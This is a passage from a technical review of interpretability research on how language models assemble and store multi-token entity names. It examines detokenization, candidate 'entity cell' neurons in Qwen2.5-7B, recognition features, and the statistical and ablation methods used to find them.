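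Kaplan and colleagues then asked whether the last token's vector contains the word itself. They used the Patchscopes method with a prompt that told the model to repeat a word twice, and checked whether it produced all the tokens of the original. The model did best with vectors from layers 5 to 7, repeating 64% of the multi-token words correctly. It could not repeat about 23% of the words from any layer's vector. They suspect that the model has no single representation of these words, though the method may also have missed some.

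The MLP blocks seem to supply the whole word. In most cases, an MLP block wrote a vector that matched the whole word, usually a few layers before the word became readable in the residual stream. Kaplan and colleagues say in their introduction that 85% of words had such an update, but the figure is 70% in the experiment they describe in detail, which used misspelled words.

To test whether these updates matter, they split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and removed the MLP updates that matched the whole word, which came from about 5% of the layers. The share of words they could read from the stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random updates had almost no effect. Some of that drop was to be expected, because they used the same method to choose the updates and to measure the effect of removing them. A second experiment avoids this problem. They split country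 names in two and asked the model for the capitals. It got 88% right normally, 74% after random removals and 41% after the targeted ones.

This narrows the process to one or two layers, but not to single neurons. Each update is the output of a whole MLP block, which in Llama2-7B has 11,008 neurons. Kaplan and colleagues describe the result as a "soft" lexicon, in which several vectors combine to form a word and the same word may be stored in more than one layer. This is their interpretation. They did not examine the neurons within a block, so they would not have noticed if a single neuron had produced most of the update for a given word.

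*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* found that, in the early layers, the vector at the last token of a multi-token word or named entity quickly loses information about the preceding tokens. This does not happen at single-token words, whose preceding tokens belong to other words. The difference also suggests that the model replaces the separate tokens with a representation of the whole word or name. The detectors that Voita and colleagues found, which suppress their own tokens, could contribute to this process.

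Feucht and colleagues used this erasure to score token sequences and find the units a model uses. High-scoring sequences include "reticulum" and "all that apply", as well as fragments of code and punctuation. The early layers apparently join any tokens that often occur together, and famous names are only one kind of common sequence. Like the other studies of whole vectors, this one does not show how many neurons join the tokens.

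### How one layer joins two pieces

Busigin and Pinter (2026) give the most detailed account so far in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They tried to separate the roles of attention and the MLP block, mostly using Llama2-7B. They took 8,933 English words that the tokenizer treats as single tokens and split them artificially, so that the model processes "poor", for example, once as a whole and once as "po" and "or".

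They measured success by the cosine similarity between the two versions' vectors near the end of the model, in layer 30 of 32. They call this similarity *canonicity*, and it is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The model's top prediction for the next token matched that of the whole word 78% of the time among the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24% of the time among the lowest fifth. When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", for instance, the model continued as if the "d" were the start of "draft" or "diet".

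Next they paired splits that succeeded with splits that failed. In one setting, the two words share their last token: "po" and "or" succeeds, with a canonicity of 0.91, while "err" and "or" fails, at 0.48. The MLP at the last position starts from the same token in both cases, so any difference must reach it through attention. In the other setting, the words share their first token: "fo" and "lder" succeeds, while "fo" and "od" fails. Attention copies nearly the same information in both cases, so the difference must come from how the model combines that information with the last token.

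The experiment itself was a transplant. Busigin and Pinter took the output of one component from the successful word and put it into the run on the failed word. They then checked whether the final vector had moved towards the successful word:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{failed}}{\text{successful} - \text{failed}}$$

When the last token was the same, transplanting the attention output of layer 1 (the second layer) closed 53% of the gap. In one set of measurements, similarity to the successful word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.91 for the successful split. No component before layer 1 had any effect. When the first token was the same, the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, but the MLP output of layer 1 closed 53%. So attention brings in information about the first token, and the MLP block combines it with the last token.

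Several checks support this. Transplanting the attention output from an unrelated word closed only 8% of the gap. On ordinary two-word phrases such as "the cat" and "a cat", the attention transplant closed 6.2%, compared with 50.8% for split words on the same measure. Most of the signal came from three of the layer's attention heads, and it was only weakly aligned with the finished word, with an average cosine of 0.053. The MLP blocks therefore still had to build most of the finished word's representation.

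Setting the MLP output of layer 1 to zero at the last position lowered canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78, the largest drop for any single MLP block. Doing the same in layer 0 caused similar damage, but it made little difference beyond layer 3. Since most of the similarity survived even the largest drop, other layers must be able to do much of the same work. Removing all 11,008 neurons in a block had a limited effect, so removing one of them would probably have very little, at least for words like these.

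Words split into more tokens took more layers. The vector at the last token closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token words and by layer 6 for six-token words. The tokens in between passed information along, each at a slightly later layer than the one before.

Busigin and Pinter found the same two stages in all twelve models they tested, from eight families. The number of layers these stages took varied with how the models represent position. In models with rotary encoding, which gives attention direct access to the distance between tokens, they took between one and five layers. In models that learn a separate vector for each position, they took five to ten. None of the twelve was a Qwen model, but Qwen2.5 also uses rotary encoding, so one would expect it to assemble names in the first few layers, where Yona and colleagues find most of their candidate cells.

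### Does smooth scaling rule out a lookup?

Busigin and Pinter go further and argue that the MLP combines its inputs continuously and does not look up discrete entries as a key-value memory would. They multiplied the layer 1 MLP output by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 4. If the MLP retrieved a stored word in an all-or-nothing way, they reason, the word should appear suddenly at some threshold. Instead, canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at $\alpha = 0$ to 0.95 at $\alpha = 1$, and then declined.

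This does not follow for a single neuron. If $r$ is the stream before the block adds its output, scaling changes the stream to

$$r + \alpha \sum_j a_j\, w^{\text{out}}_j$$

The scaling happens after the neurons have responded, so it leaves the activations $a_j$ unchanged. If a single neuron $k$ encoded the name, the stream would become $r + \alpha\, a_k w^{\text{out}}_k$, which changes as smoothly with $\alpha$ as it does when many neurons contribute. In a key-value memory, any threshold is in the match between the input and the key, which this experiment doesn't alter. A jump would appear only if later layers had an all-or-nothing response to the result.

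Averaging could also hide a jump. If each word had a threshold at a different value of $\alpha$, the average over many words would still rise gradually. A better test would vary the block's input, for example by gradually strengthening the attention signal, and check whether individual neurons switch on abruptly. The experiment is evidence that later layers respond to the strength of the MLP's output, but it doesn't show how many neurons produced that output.

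A more basic problem with applying these results to names is that Busigin and Pinter needed words that exist as single tokens, because they compare against the whole word. "Barack Obama" has no single-token version, so their method can't measure whether the model has put it together correctly. They acknowledge this and list proper names among the cases they had to leave open. They also converted their word lists to lower case, which removes most of the names that do exist as one token.

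The artificial splits may even hide dedicated neurons. "Poor" rarely appears as "po" and "or" in training, so there is little pressure on a model to develop a neuron for that sequence, and it has to use a general method for joining the pieces. "Barack Obama" appears many times as the same sequence of tokens, which is when a dedicated neuron would be most useful. The model also already has a vector for the whole word "poor", which the joined pieces lead back to, but it has to learn one for Obama.

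### Where the two views are compatible

Detokenization and entity cells can both exist in one model. In the simplest case, attention and the first MLP blocks would combine "Barack" and "Obama" into a pattern over many neurons, and a neuron in layer 2 would then activate in response to that pattern and add its own vector. That neuron would be an entity cell, but it would depend on the distributed process before it. The timing in models with rotary encoding is compatible with this order, since these models combine two-token words within the first few layers.

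A single neuron could also be part of this process, contributing an unusually large term to the sum that detokenization produces. The main neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for compound words are an example. If so, the two views differ about how much of the sum comes from its largest term, which could vary from name to name. In simplified models of superposition, the most frequent and important features tend to get their own neurons, while rarer ones share. A language model might likewise have a single neuron for Obama but only a pattern across many neurons for a local politician.

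A researcher could distinguish these two roles by silencing the neuron and then using Patchscopes to prompt the model to repeat the name. If the neuron only reads the finished pattern, the pattern is still in the residual stream, and the model should still be able to repeat "Barack Obama" even if it can no longer retrieve his birthplace. If the neuron helps build the pattern, the name should become harder to recover, and the size of the loss would indicate how much of the pattern the neuron had supplied.

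## How the layers are searched for an entity's neuron

To test whether a neuron encodes Barack Obama, a researcher first has to pick one of the 530,432 MLP neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. Yona and colleagues look for a neuron that is consistently and unusually active at Obama's name, because a neuron that encodes him should respond this way whatever else the sentence is about.

### The procedure

The search for one entity has five steps:

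1. Run the model on 399 generic unfinished statements, such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in". For every neuron, record the activation at the end of each statement, then compute the mean and standard deviation over all 399.
2. Insert the entity's name into prompts of the form "The [attribute] of [entity]", such as "The reputation of Barack Obama".
3. Run the model on these prompts and record every neuron's activation at the last token of the name.
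4. Normalise each activation by expressing it as a number of standard deviations from the neuron's mean on the generic statements.
5. Give each neuron a stability score, which is high if its normalised activations are large and similar to one another. The neuron with the highest score in the whole model is the candidate cell.

For any neuron $j$ in the model, let $a_j(x)$ be its activation on prompt $x$, and let $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ be its mean and standard deviation from step 1. The normalised activation is

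$$z_j(x) = \frac{a_j(x) - \mu_j}{\sigma_j + \epsilon}$$

and the stability score over the entity's prompts $x_1, \dots, x_K$ is

$$S_j = \frac{\left(\text{mean}_i\, z_j(x_i)\right)^2}{\text{std}_i\, z_j(x_i) + \epsilon}$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero.

Activations need to be normalised because some neurons are active on almost any text. An activation of 2 means little if the neuron's average is also 2, but a lot if the neuron is nearly always close to zero. Squaring the mean removes its sign, which suits a gated model like Qwen, whose neurons can activate positively or negatively.

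Squaring can also give a high score to a neuron that outputs almost nothing when the model reads the entity's name. For example, a neuron that is usually active at the ends of generic statements but switches off at Obama's name might have a normalised activation of about −2 in every prompt, with hardly any spread. An ablation test should identify such a neuron, because its raw activation is near zero and multiplying it by −3 changes very little.

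The stability score measures only a neuron's activity and doesn't take the model's answers into account, so a candidate neuron may have no influence on what the model says about the entity. Earlier work on "knowledge neurons" instead used gradients to estimate how much each neuron affects an answer.

Yona and colleagues list 100 attributes for the prompts, from "origin" and "reputation" to "revenue" and "market share". Many suit companies better than people, so a prompt can read "The market share of Barack Obama". The prompts are also less varied than 100 attributes suggest, because each one begins with "The" and has "of" right before the name. They therefore test whether a neuron's response stays steady when the attribute changes, but not when the name appears in the middle of a news story or a line of dialogue.

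### What happens with two prompts

In the paper's settings, the search uses two prompts per entity, even though the list of attributes is longer. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that so few prompts can make the results for individual entities unstable.

For example, a neuron might have a mean activation of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the generic statements. In two prompts about Obama its activations are 2.5 and 2.9, which become 12 and 14 after normalisation. These have a mean of 13 and a standard deviation of 1, so the score is 13² / 1 = 169. A second neuron has the same mean and standard deviation on the generic statements, but its activations at Obama's name are 0.700 and 0.704, which become 3.00 and 3.02. These have a mean of 3.01 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so the score is about 906.

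The second neuron wins by a factor of five, although it responds less than a quarter as strongly. Its two activations are almost equal, and with only two prompts that could easily be a coincidence. (Some software divides by K − 1 when it computes a standard deviation. With two prompts this lowers every score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.)

Coincidences matter more when the search covers many neurons. Suppose that 1,000 neurons have normalised activations around 3, with a random variation of 0.5 from prompt to prompt. In the neuron whose two activations are closest, they will typically differ by less than 0.001, which gives a score above 18,000. A neuron with activations around 13 and the same random variation would typically score about 700. Twenty activations are very unlikely to agree by chance, so with 20 prompts the weak neurons would score around 18 and the strong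 one around 340.

Rounding could make this worse. Researchers often run models of this size in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.7, neighbouring values in this format are about 0.004 apart, so two activations closer together than that can be rounded to the same number. The standard deviation is then exactly zero, so only $\epsilon$ remains in the denominator. A neuron with two identical normalised activations of 3 would score 9 million, and one with two identical activations above 0.013 would still score higher than the neuron that scored 169. If the activations were stored in this format and the search used two prompts, it would in effect pick the strongest neuron among those whose two activations were identical.

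There is good evidence that most of the results aren't due to this kind of luck. Yona and colleagues repeated the search on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model trained further to follow instructions, and found the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities. Further training changes the parameters slightly, which should be enough to undo most chance agreements in the third decimal place. A real entity neuron that barely activates on generic text could also have a normalised activation far above 13, which would make it much harder to beat by chance. Luck could still explain the result for an individual entity. A simple check would be to find the neuron with two prompts and test whether it still ranks first on twenty new ones.

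### Where the top neurons are

In Qwen2.5-7B, 198 of the 200 entities (99%) have their top neuron in layers 0 to 5. These six layers contain about 21% of the model's neurons, so an even spread would have put only about 43 there. The full list of candidates gives these totals:

| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 22 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 16 | 59 | 62 | 35 | 18 | 8 | 1 | 1 |

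The two exceptions are *Power* in layer 22 and *Saw* in layer 27, both titles that are also everyday words.

Several entities in layer 0 have names that end in a common word, such as "Back to the Future", "Doctor Who" and "Brussels Capital Region". A neuron in layer 0 comes after only one attention block, so it may well be responding mostly to "Future" or "Region". None of the 16 candidates in layer 0 passed the automated checks that Yona and colleagues applied afterwards, while all eight in layer 5 did. Being in an early layer is itself one of these checks, so finding all the trustworthy cells in early layers is not separate evidence.

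Yona and colleagues describe the concentration in early layers as "an empirical pattern not imposed by the architecture". That is right, since the ranking treats all 28 layers alike, but the score might favour early layers whether or not entity cells exist.

### Does the score favour early layers?

The effect of the score is easier to see in terms of the original activations. Let $m$ be a neuron's mean activation at the entity's name and $s$ its standard deviation over the prompts about that entity. Leaving out $\epsilon$ and the indices, the score becomes

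$$S = \frac{\left((m-\mu)/\sigma\right)^2}{s/\sigma} = \frac{(m-\mu)^2}{\sigma\, s}$$

A neuron therefore scores well if its activation at the name is far from its usual value, and if its activation varies little both among the prompts about the entity ($s$) and among the generic statements ($\sigma$). Doubling all the activations in a layer would not change the scores, so later layers do not score higher just because their activations are larger. But both kinds of variation could plausibly be smaller in early layers.

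The two prompts about Obama differ only in the attribute. At his last name, that difference can reach a neuron in layer 1 only through the two attention blocks before it. By layer 20, the vector at the same position has been through 21 attention blocks and 20 MLP blocks, and it may already contain information for predicting text about his reputation or his revenue. So $s$ is probably smaller in the early layers for any neuron, including those unrelated to entities.

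The generic statements may have a similar effect on $\sigma$. They stop just before the missing answer, so many of them probably end in a function word like "in" or "is". In the first layers, a neuron's activation depends mainly on the current token, so it will be similar for every statement that ends in "in". In later layers, the computation at "in" differs considerably depending on whether the answer is a city or a year.

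Suppose an early neuron and a later one both shift by 2 at Obama's name. If the early one has $s = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, its score is 4 / 0.02 = 200. If the later one has $s = 0.4$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, its score is 4 / 0.2 = 20. These numbers are invented, but a moderate difference in variability like this could put nearly all the highest-scoring neurons in the early layers.

Some early neurons do depend on the surrounding text. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes such neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, including one that distinguishes American from Commonwealth English. Some attention heads in that layer roughly add up what the surrounding text contains, and the neurons respond to the total. But a prompt like "The reputation of Barack Obama" has hardly any surrounding text, and changing one word of it might not change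 even these neurons' activations much.

The layer totals give a better reason to doubt that the score alone explains the Qwen pattern. If low variability determined which neurons ranked highest, layer 0 should have the most top neurons, since its neurons have received the least context. It has only 16, compared with 59 in layer 1 and 62 in layer 2. For names of several tokens, this may be because one attention block is too little to combine the tokens. But that doesn't explain why names like "Japan" and "Paris", which are probably single tokens, also have their top neurons in layer 1. With the same score, the top neurons in four models from other families are spread across a wider and deeper range of layers, so the score doesn't automatically produce the Qwen pattern.

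The early layers probably contain neurons that respond strongly to particular names, but the 99% figure likely overstates how concentrated they are. Comparing each neuron only with others in its own layer would help to separate the two effects, as would using a much wider range of prompts so that early neurons could vary too.

### The missing comparison with other names

Comparing a name with the ends of generic statements can also give high scores to neurons that aren't specific to that name. A neuron that responds to nouns, capital letters or people will be much more active at "Obama" than at "in", so it would score high for Obama and equally high for Trump and Lincoln. The formula doesn't lower a neuron's score for responding to other entities.

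The results suggest that neurons for names in general rarely rank first. Such a neuron would be the top one for many entities, but the 200 entities have 197 different top neurons. The seven American presidents identifiable by full name in the list each have a different one. But the list includes only the top neuron for each entity, so it doesn't show how selective these neurons are. Obama's top neuron could also rank second for Jefferson and third for Lincoln.

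Three pairs of entities share a neuron: Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. In each pair, both names end in the same word. Japan and the Empire of Japan are arguably the same country at different times, but Troy is a city and Helen of Troy is a woman, so a neuron that ranks first for both is most likely responding to the word "Troy". The only other pair on the list with the same last word, Mexico and New Mexico, has different neurons in different layers. The search can therefore find neurons that depend on more than the last word, but it can also return neurons that don't, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

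One remedy would be to compute the baseline mean and standard deviation from prompts about the other 199 entities instead of from generic statements, reading the activation at the last token of each name. A neuron for nouns or for people would then have a high mean and a large standard deviation, so its normalised activation at "Obama" would be unremarkable. Only a neuron that was much more active for Obama than for almost all the others would score well. This would add almost no computation, since the search already runs the model on prompts about every entity.

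A more basic control is to run the same search on things that are not entities. Yona and colleagues don't report one. It would need two sets of prompts, one with ordinary words, as in "The origin of bread" or "The cost of justice", and one with invented names made of familiar parts, such as "Gary Obama". If the top neurons for these prompts were also in layers 0 to 5 and had similar scores, then neither the layers nor the scores would be evidence that the model has neurons for entities. Much lower scores would make the candidates for real entities far more convincing.

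This comparison has to use the highest-scoring neuron for each word, not an average or a random neuron, so that each control neuron is picked from as many candidates as the Obama neuron.

The everyday words among the titles in PopQA-200 provide a rough version of the first set. Prompts like "The purpose of Flight" and "The cost of Rent" contain little that points to the film or the musical. The top neurons for *Cars*, *Drive*, *Flight*, *Heart*, *Lost* and *Rent* are still all in layers 1 and 2, like those for people and cities. This weakly suggests that the search finds early neurons for words in general. However, the model may identify the word as a title from its capital letter in the middle of a sentence, and the list of candidates doesn't include their scores.

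### Searching for recognition

Another way to search is to compare names a model can recall facts about with names it can't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with features learned by sparse autoencoders, mainly in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They collected basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model about them. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got everything wrong, and they discarded the rest.

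Next they recorded which learned features were active at the last token of each name. For every feature, they calculated

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where $f$ is the share of prompts in which the feature is active. A feature that is active for 90% of the known players and 5% of the unknown ones scores 0.85 for players. They computed this separately for the four types of entity and kept the lowest of the four scores, so a feature could do well only if it worked for all of them. They also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens, which removes features that respond to text in general. A second score, with the two shares swapped, picks out features for unknown entities.

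The best of these recognition features respond to whether the model knows an entity, regardless of which entity it is. One is active on known entities such as "LeBron James", "San Francisco" and "12 Angry Men", and another on unknown ones such as the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the invented film "20 Angry Men". The second is also active on "Michael Joordan", so here one extra letter makes a famous name count as unknown.

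The features also affect the model's behaviour. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the feature for unknown entities in the chat version of the smaller Gemma model, it refused to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities and also refused to say where LeBron James was born. When they strengthened the feature for known entities, the model made up a date of birth for Wilson Brown. These interventions were strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream. The feature for unknown entities also reduced attention to the name from the later heads that normally retrieve the entity's attributes.

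Recognition looks clearest in later layers than those containing the candidate neurons in Qwen. In the smaller Gemma model, which has 26 layers, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. Features in earlier layers were less reliable and more tied to one type of entity. The score counts only how often a feature is active, so it isn't biased toward features that vary little from prompt to prompt. But the two searches test for different properties in different models, and a model could well identify an entity in layer 2 and establish several layers later that it has facts about that entity.

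### A recognition neuron in GPT-2 Small

These features inspired *Localising recognition*, an online post from 2025 that searches for the neurons behind them using just ten phrases. The five known phrases are "George Bush", "hot dog", "Social Security", "real estate" and "Air Force", and the five unknown ones include "Shark car" and "Bottle Loop". The post looks for neurons in GPT-2 Small that activate above 0 on all the known phrases and below 0.05 on all the unknown ones. One neuron in the first layer, number 2,946 (labelled 0.2946 in the post), meets both conditions.

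With only ten phrases, a neuron could meet all ten conditions by chance. A neuron that was active on a random half of all phrases would do so about once in 1,000 cases, and each layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons. To address this, the post works out how the neuron recognises a phrase, then uses that mechanism to predict other phrases it should respond to.

The mechanism has two parts. The first is the current token, which raises the neuron's input if it is a likely second word of a pair, as "Bush" is. The second comes from one of the layer's 12 attention heads, head 7, which looks at nearby tokens. If the current word and the one before it form a familiar pair, the head directs almost all its attention to the previous word. If they don't, it spreads its attention over about five recent tokens. Roughly, the neuron's input before the activation function is

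$$p \approx d(b) + \sum_i A_i\, c(t_i)$$

where $d(b)$ is the contribution of the current token $b$, $A_i$ is the share of the head's attention on token $t_i$, and $c(t_i)$ is what that token contributes through the head. Words that often begin a pair, such as "George", have a high $c$, and filler words like "the" have a negative one.

Suppose that "George" contributes 3 and every filler word contributes −1. At "George Bush", the head might put 90% of its attention on "George" and 10% on filler, which adds 2.6 to the neuron's input. If it spread its attention evenly over "George" and four filler words, it would add −0.2. The difference comes from how concentrated the attention is, so a text consisting only of words that begin pairs could in principle activate the neuron when it shouldn't be active.

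The head can't store an exact list of familiar pairs. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs of tokens, and the head matches them through a matrix of rank 64, so it compares only 64 numbers per token. Some unfamiliar pairs will match by accident. Since most of these pairs hardly ever occur in real text, training does little to correct these matches.

The author used the weights alone to compute which pairs should activate the neuron. The list includes "Tom Brady", "Hillary Clinton", "Super Bowl" and "stock market", but also "Pope Anna", "Orlando Lightning" and "liquid fortune". An earlier version of the work, *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, estimates that at least half of the pairs in its own list are real. Many of that list's errors combine a famous surname with the wrong first name, and "Marshall Kong" appears alongside "Hong Kong". The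 author reports that the neuron's activation is typically around 2 for familiar pairs and minimal for others, that it misses some familiar names, and that it is one of several similar neurons. The idea of looking for a few such neurons came from the work on sparse probing.

A search based only on consistency could mistake neuron 0.2946 for an entity cell. The neuron is active at "George Bush" and presumably silent at the end of "The Eiffel Tower is located in". If its activation stayed close to 2 from prompt to prompt, it would get a high stability score for Bush, Tom Brady, the Super Bowl and real estate, even though it encodes none of them. Because the top neurons in Qwen2.5-7B are varied, one general neuron of this kind is unlikely to explain the results there. But a narrower neuron that is active only for familiar pairs ending in a particular surname would be much harder to distinguish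 from an entity cell.

The post also suggests why a model would have a recognition neuron. If names are stored in superposition, an unfamiliar pair will partly activate the neurons of several familiar ones, and the model could process this interference as a real match. A separate signal that the pair is familiar would let later layers ignore the interference when the signal is absent. On this explanation, the neuron is useful because names are spread over shared neurons, as the detokenization view holds.

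## Whether silencing the neuron removes knowledge of the entity

The search selects neurons that are active at an entity's name, whether or not the model uses their output. To test whether the model's answers depend on a selected neuron, Yona and colleagues change its activation and then ask the model about the entity.

### The ablation test

The experiment multiplies the neuron's activation at every token of the prompt by a factor $\alpha$, which is lowered from 1 (no change) to −3 in 20 steps. Most of the effect reportedly comes from the tokens where the neuron would normally be active. Scaling the activation only at the last token of the name would be a stricter test, because the neuron might also respond to another word in the question.

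At each step they compute a retention score, which measures how much of the model's knowledge about the entity is left. The score has to allow for guessing. If a question asks for the political party of an unknown American, a model will still give "Democratic" a fair probability. The researchers therefore replace the entity's name with a few unseen names and average the log-probabilities that the model gives to the correct answer. They describe the score only in words, but this formula fits the description:

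$$R(\alpha) = \frac{\log p_\alpha - \log p_{\text{unseen}}}{\log p_1 - \log p_{\text{unseen}}}$$

Here $p_\alpha$ is the probability of the correct answer when the activation is scaled by $\alpha$, and $\log p_{\text{unseen}}$ is the average for the unseen names. A score of 1 means the intervention made no difference, and a score of 0 means the correct answer is no more likely than it would be for an unseen name.

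Scaling neuron L2-N10941 at $\alpha = -3$ lowered the score for Obama from 1.0 to 0.123. If the model gave "Hawaii" a probability of 50% after Obama's name and 1% after an unseen name, a score of 0.123 would correspond to a probability of about 1.6%. The same intervention lowered the score for Donald Trump only to 0.996, or about 49% in this example. Trump is a sensible control because reversing a neuron for American presidents should have affected both men.

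A low score does not by itself show that the model has lost knowledge of the entity, because the correct answer also becomes less likely if the model starts to produce nonsense. Yona and colleagues checked for such collapse and report that the model could still continue the prompt fluently, though they do not define collapse numerically. The wrong answers would help distinguish the two cases, because a model that no longer identifies Obama but otherwise works normally should name some other birthplace, while a badly disrupted one might not name a place at all.

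### Which neurons pass

Yona and colleagues ran the test on the top neuron for each of the 200 entities, and 131 passed. They call these neurons trustworthy. They present only Obama's neuron in detail; for each of the others, they list only whether it passed.

Their descriptions of the filter differ. The results section defines a trustworthy cell as a neuron whose suppression causes a substantial loss for its entity without destabilising the model. The appendix adds that the neuron should be in an early layer. The methods section describes an injection test, in which the researchers activate the neuron at a placeholder and measure how likely the correct answer becomes. Only 75 of the 131 trustworthy cells meet the criterion for injection success that the researchers use elsewhere, so that criterion can't have been a requirement. The filter was most likely based on suppression, but none of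 the descriptions gives a threshold for how large the loss must be.

People passed least often, at 26 of 48 (54%), compared with 56 of 82 locations (68%) and 45 of 64 films and other works (70%). Yona and colleagues report better coverage for popular entities, but in this list George Washington, Mark Twain, China and Italy all failed, while the wrestler Chris Jericho passed.

In this test, a neuron can count as "entity-specific" for more than one entity. The neuron shared by Madrid and Atlético de Madrid passed for both, as did the one shared by Japan and the Empire of Japan. Reversing the Madrid neuron therefore damages answers about both a city and a football club, and the neuron counts as specific only because the control was neither of them. The neuron shared by Troy and Helen of Troy passed for Troy but failed for Helen, so a neuron can rank first for a name without much influence on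 the answers about it.

Some of the 131 neurons may have passed without the model losing any facts. Yona and colleagues used two PopQA questions per entity, or 262 for the trustworthy set. Without any intervention, the model's five most likely tokens included the first token of a correct answer for only 109 of these questions. By this measure, the model could answer a question about at most 109 of the 131 entities, so at least 22 entities passed even though the model could answer neither of their questions.

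The retention score is unreliable for such entities because the denominator is small. If the correct answer has a probability of 2% after the real name and 1.5% after an unseen one, a drop from 2% to 1.55% gives a score of 0.11, as low as Obama's, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. Requiring a minimum difference between the two probabilities would prevent this, but the paper doesn't mention such a rule.

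Two questions are also too few to show that a neuron gives access to everything the model knows about an entity. When the Google DeepMind team ablated neurons for nine facts about Michael Jordan, they found that different facts depended on different neurons. Yona and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a narrow range of relations.

### Removing a contribution and reversing it

At $\alpha = -3$, the test does much more than remove the neuron. It changes the stream by $-3a\,w^{\text{out}} - a\,w^{\text{out}} = -4a\,w^{\text{out}}$, or four times the neuron's normal contribution. This matters most if other neurons also help to identify Obama. Suppose that L2-N10941 supplies a quarter of the signal that later layers use to identify him, that other neurons supply the rest, and that the contributions simply add up:

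| $\alpha$ | This neuron | Other neurons | Total signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| −1 | −25 | 75 | 50 |
| −3 | −75 | 75 | 0 |

If a neuron supplies a quarter of the signal, removing it leaves three quarters, which may well be enough for the model to answer correctly. Multiplying its activation by −3 cancels the signal completely. We would therefore expect a score close to zero at −3 whether the neuron supplies all of the signal or only a quarter. Gurnee and colleagues found the second arrangement, with one main neuron and several minor ones, for some compound words.

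The result at $\alpha = 0$ would help separate these cases. One of the 20 steps between 1 and −3 falls at or very near zero, so the researchers have this measurement for Obama, but in the text they quote scores only for the two ends of the range. They say the test establishes that the neurons are necessary for recall. Only the result at zero can show that, because a component is necessary if the model fails without it.

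Reversing the activation also adds noise. Pochinkov and colleagues suggest that each neuron has a default activation, usually near zero, and that an ablation does more damage the further it moves the neuron from that default. When they disabled half the attention neurons in Mistral 7B, setting each one to its most common value did the least harm. At $\alpha = -3$, an entity cell's activation is −3 times its value at the entity's name, and the later layers may never have received such an input in training.

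Scaling the activation up could show how much of the damage is due to noise. At $\alpha = 5$ the stream changes by $+4a\,w^{\text{out}}$, which is the same size as the change at $\alpha = -3$ but in the opposite direction. If the neuron represents Obama, answers about him should stay largely intact, or at least suffer much less than at $\alpha = -3$. If they get equally bad, the size of the change is probably the cause. This check is worth running because of a result in the online post *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, which describes a neuron in layer 18 of a language model that helps the model answer "Austin". Moderate increases in the neuron's activation made "Austin" slightly more likely relative to the word "the", but large changes in either direction made it much less likely.

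### Which controls are missing

The Trump result is weaker evidence than it seems, because multiplying an activation near zero by −3 leaves it near zero. If L2-N10941 is inactive at Trump's name, the intervention barely changes anything in prompts about him, so his score has to stay close to 1. The control confirms that the neuron is selective between these two men, but it doesn't show that the model can tolerate a change of this size that is unrelated to the entity.

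A researcher could test this by adding the exact vector that the intervention adds at Obama's name at Trump's name instead. If the vector specifically cancels Obama's identity, the model should still recall most facts about Trump, but if it simply disrupts the computation, recall of those facts should also get worse.

A second control would use other neurons in the same layer that are about as active at Obama's name and write vectors of about the same length. If reversing them also removes the model's knowledge of Obama, the effect isn't specific to L2-N10941. Randomly chosen neurons would be a weak control, because most of them are probably almost inactive at the name, so scaling them would do very little. The next-ranked neurons in the search for Obama are the natural choice, but Yona and colleagues don't report ablating them.

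Without such a comparison, the total of 131 is hard to interpret. 131 out of 200 would be strong evidence for entity cells if 5% of equally active neurons passed the same filter, but weak evidence if half of them did. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) uses this kind of baseline to study neurons that affect whether a model relies on its prompt or on its stored knowledge. It compares the effect of ablating those neurons with the effects of ablating 100 random sets of the same size. In Phi-1.5, the effect of the chosen neurons was in the top 1% of that distribution.

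Silencing random neurons sometimes does much of the same damage. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested nine neurons in Google's Gemma 3 4B that are supposed to be involved in false answers. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on a trivia test from 49.6% to 47.2%. Setting random neurons from the same layers to zero lowered it to 48.2%, so more than half of the drop did not depend on which neurons they chose. The effect of the chosen neurons was still statistically significant. But across three datasets, 19 of the 22 neurons they selected were strongly correlated with other neurons, and they conclude that the selected neurons were not uniquely necessary. Their selection method is known to pick arbitrarily among correlated neurons, which isn't true of the stability score. Still, a search that returns only the top neuron can't show whether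 others carry the same information.

The test also needs many more control entities. A neuron's influence on Trump does not show how it influences Michelle Obama, Joe Biden or Hawaii. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons that respond very strongly to one concept consistently respond to others too. Testing each of 200 neurons on two questions about each of 200 entities would take 80,000 short runs for a single value of $\alpha$, which is feasible on one GPU. If the neurons are specific, each should damage the answers about its own entity and few others. The Madrid neuron shows that there would be exceptions, and testing every neuron on every entity would show how many.

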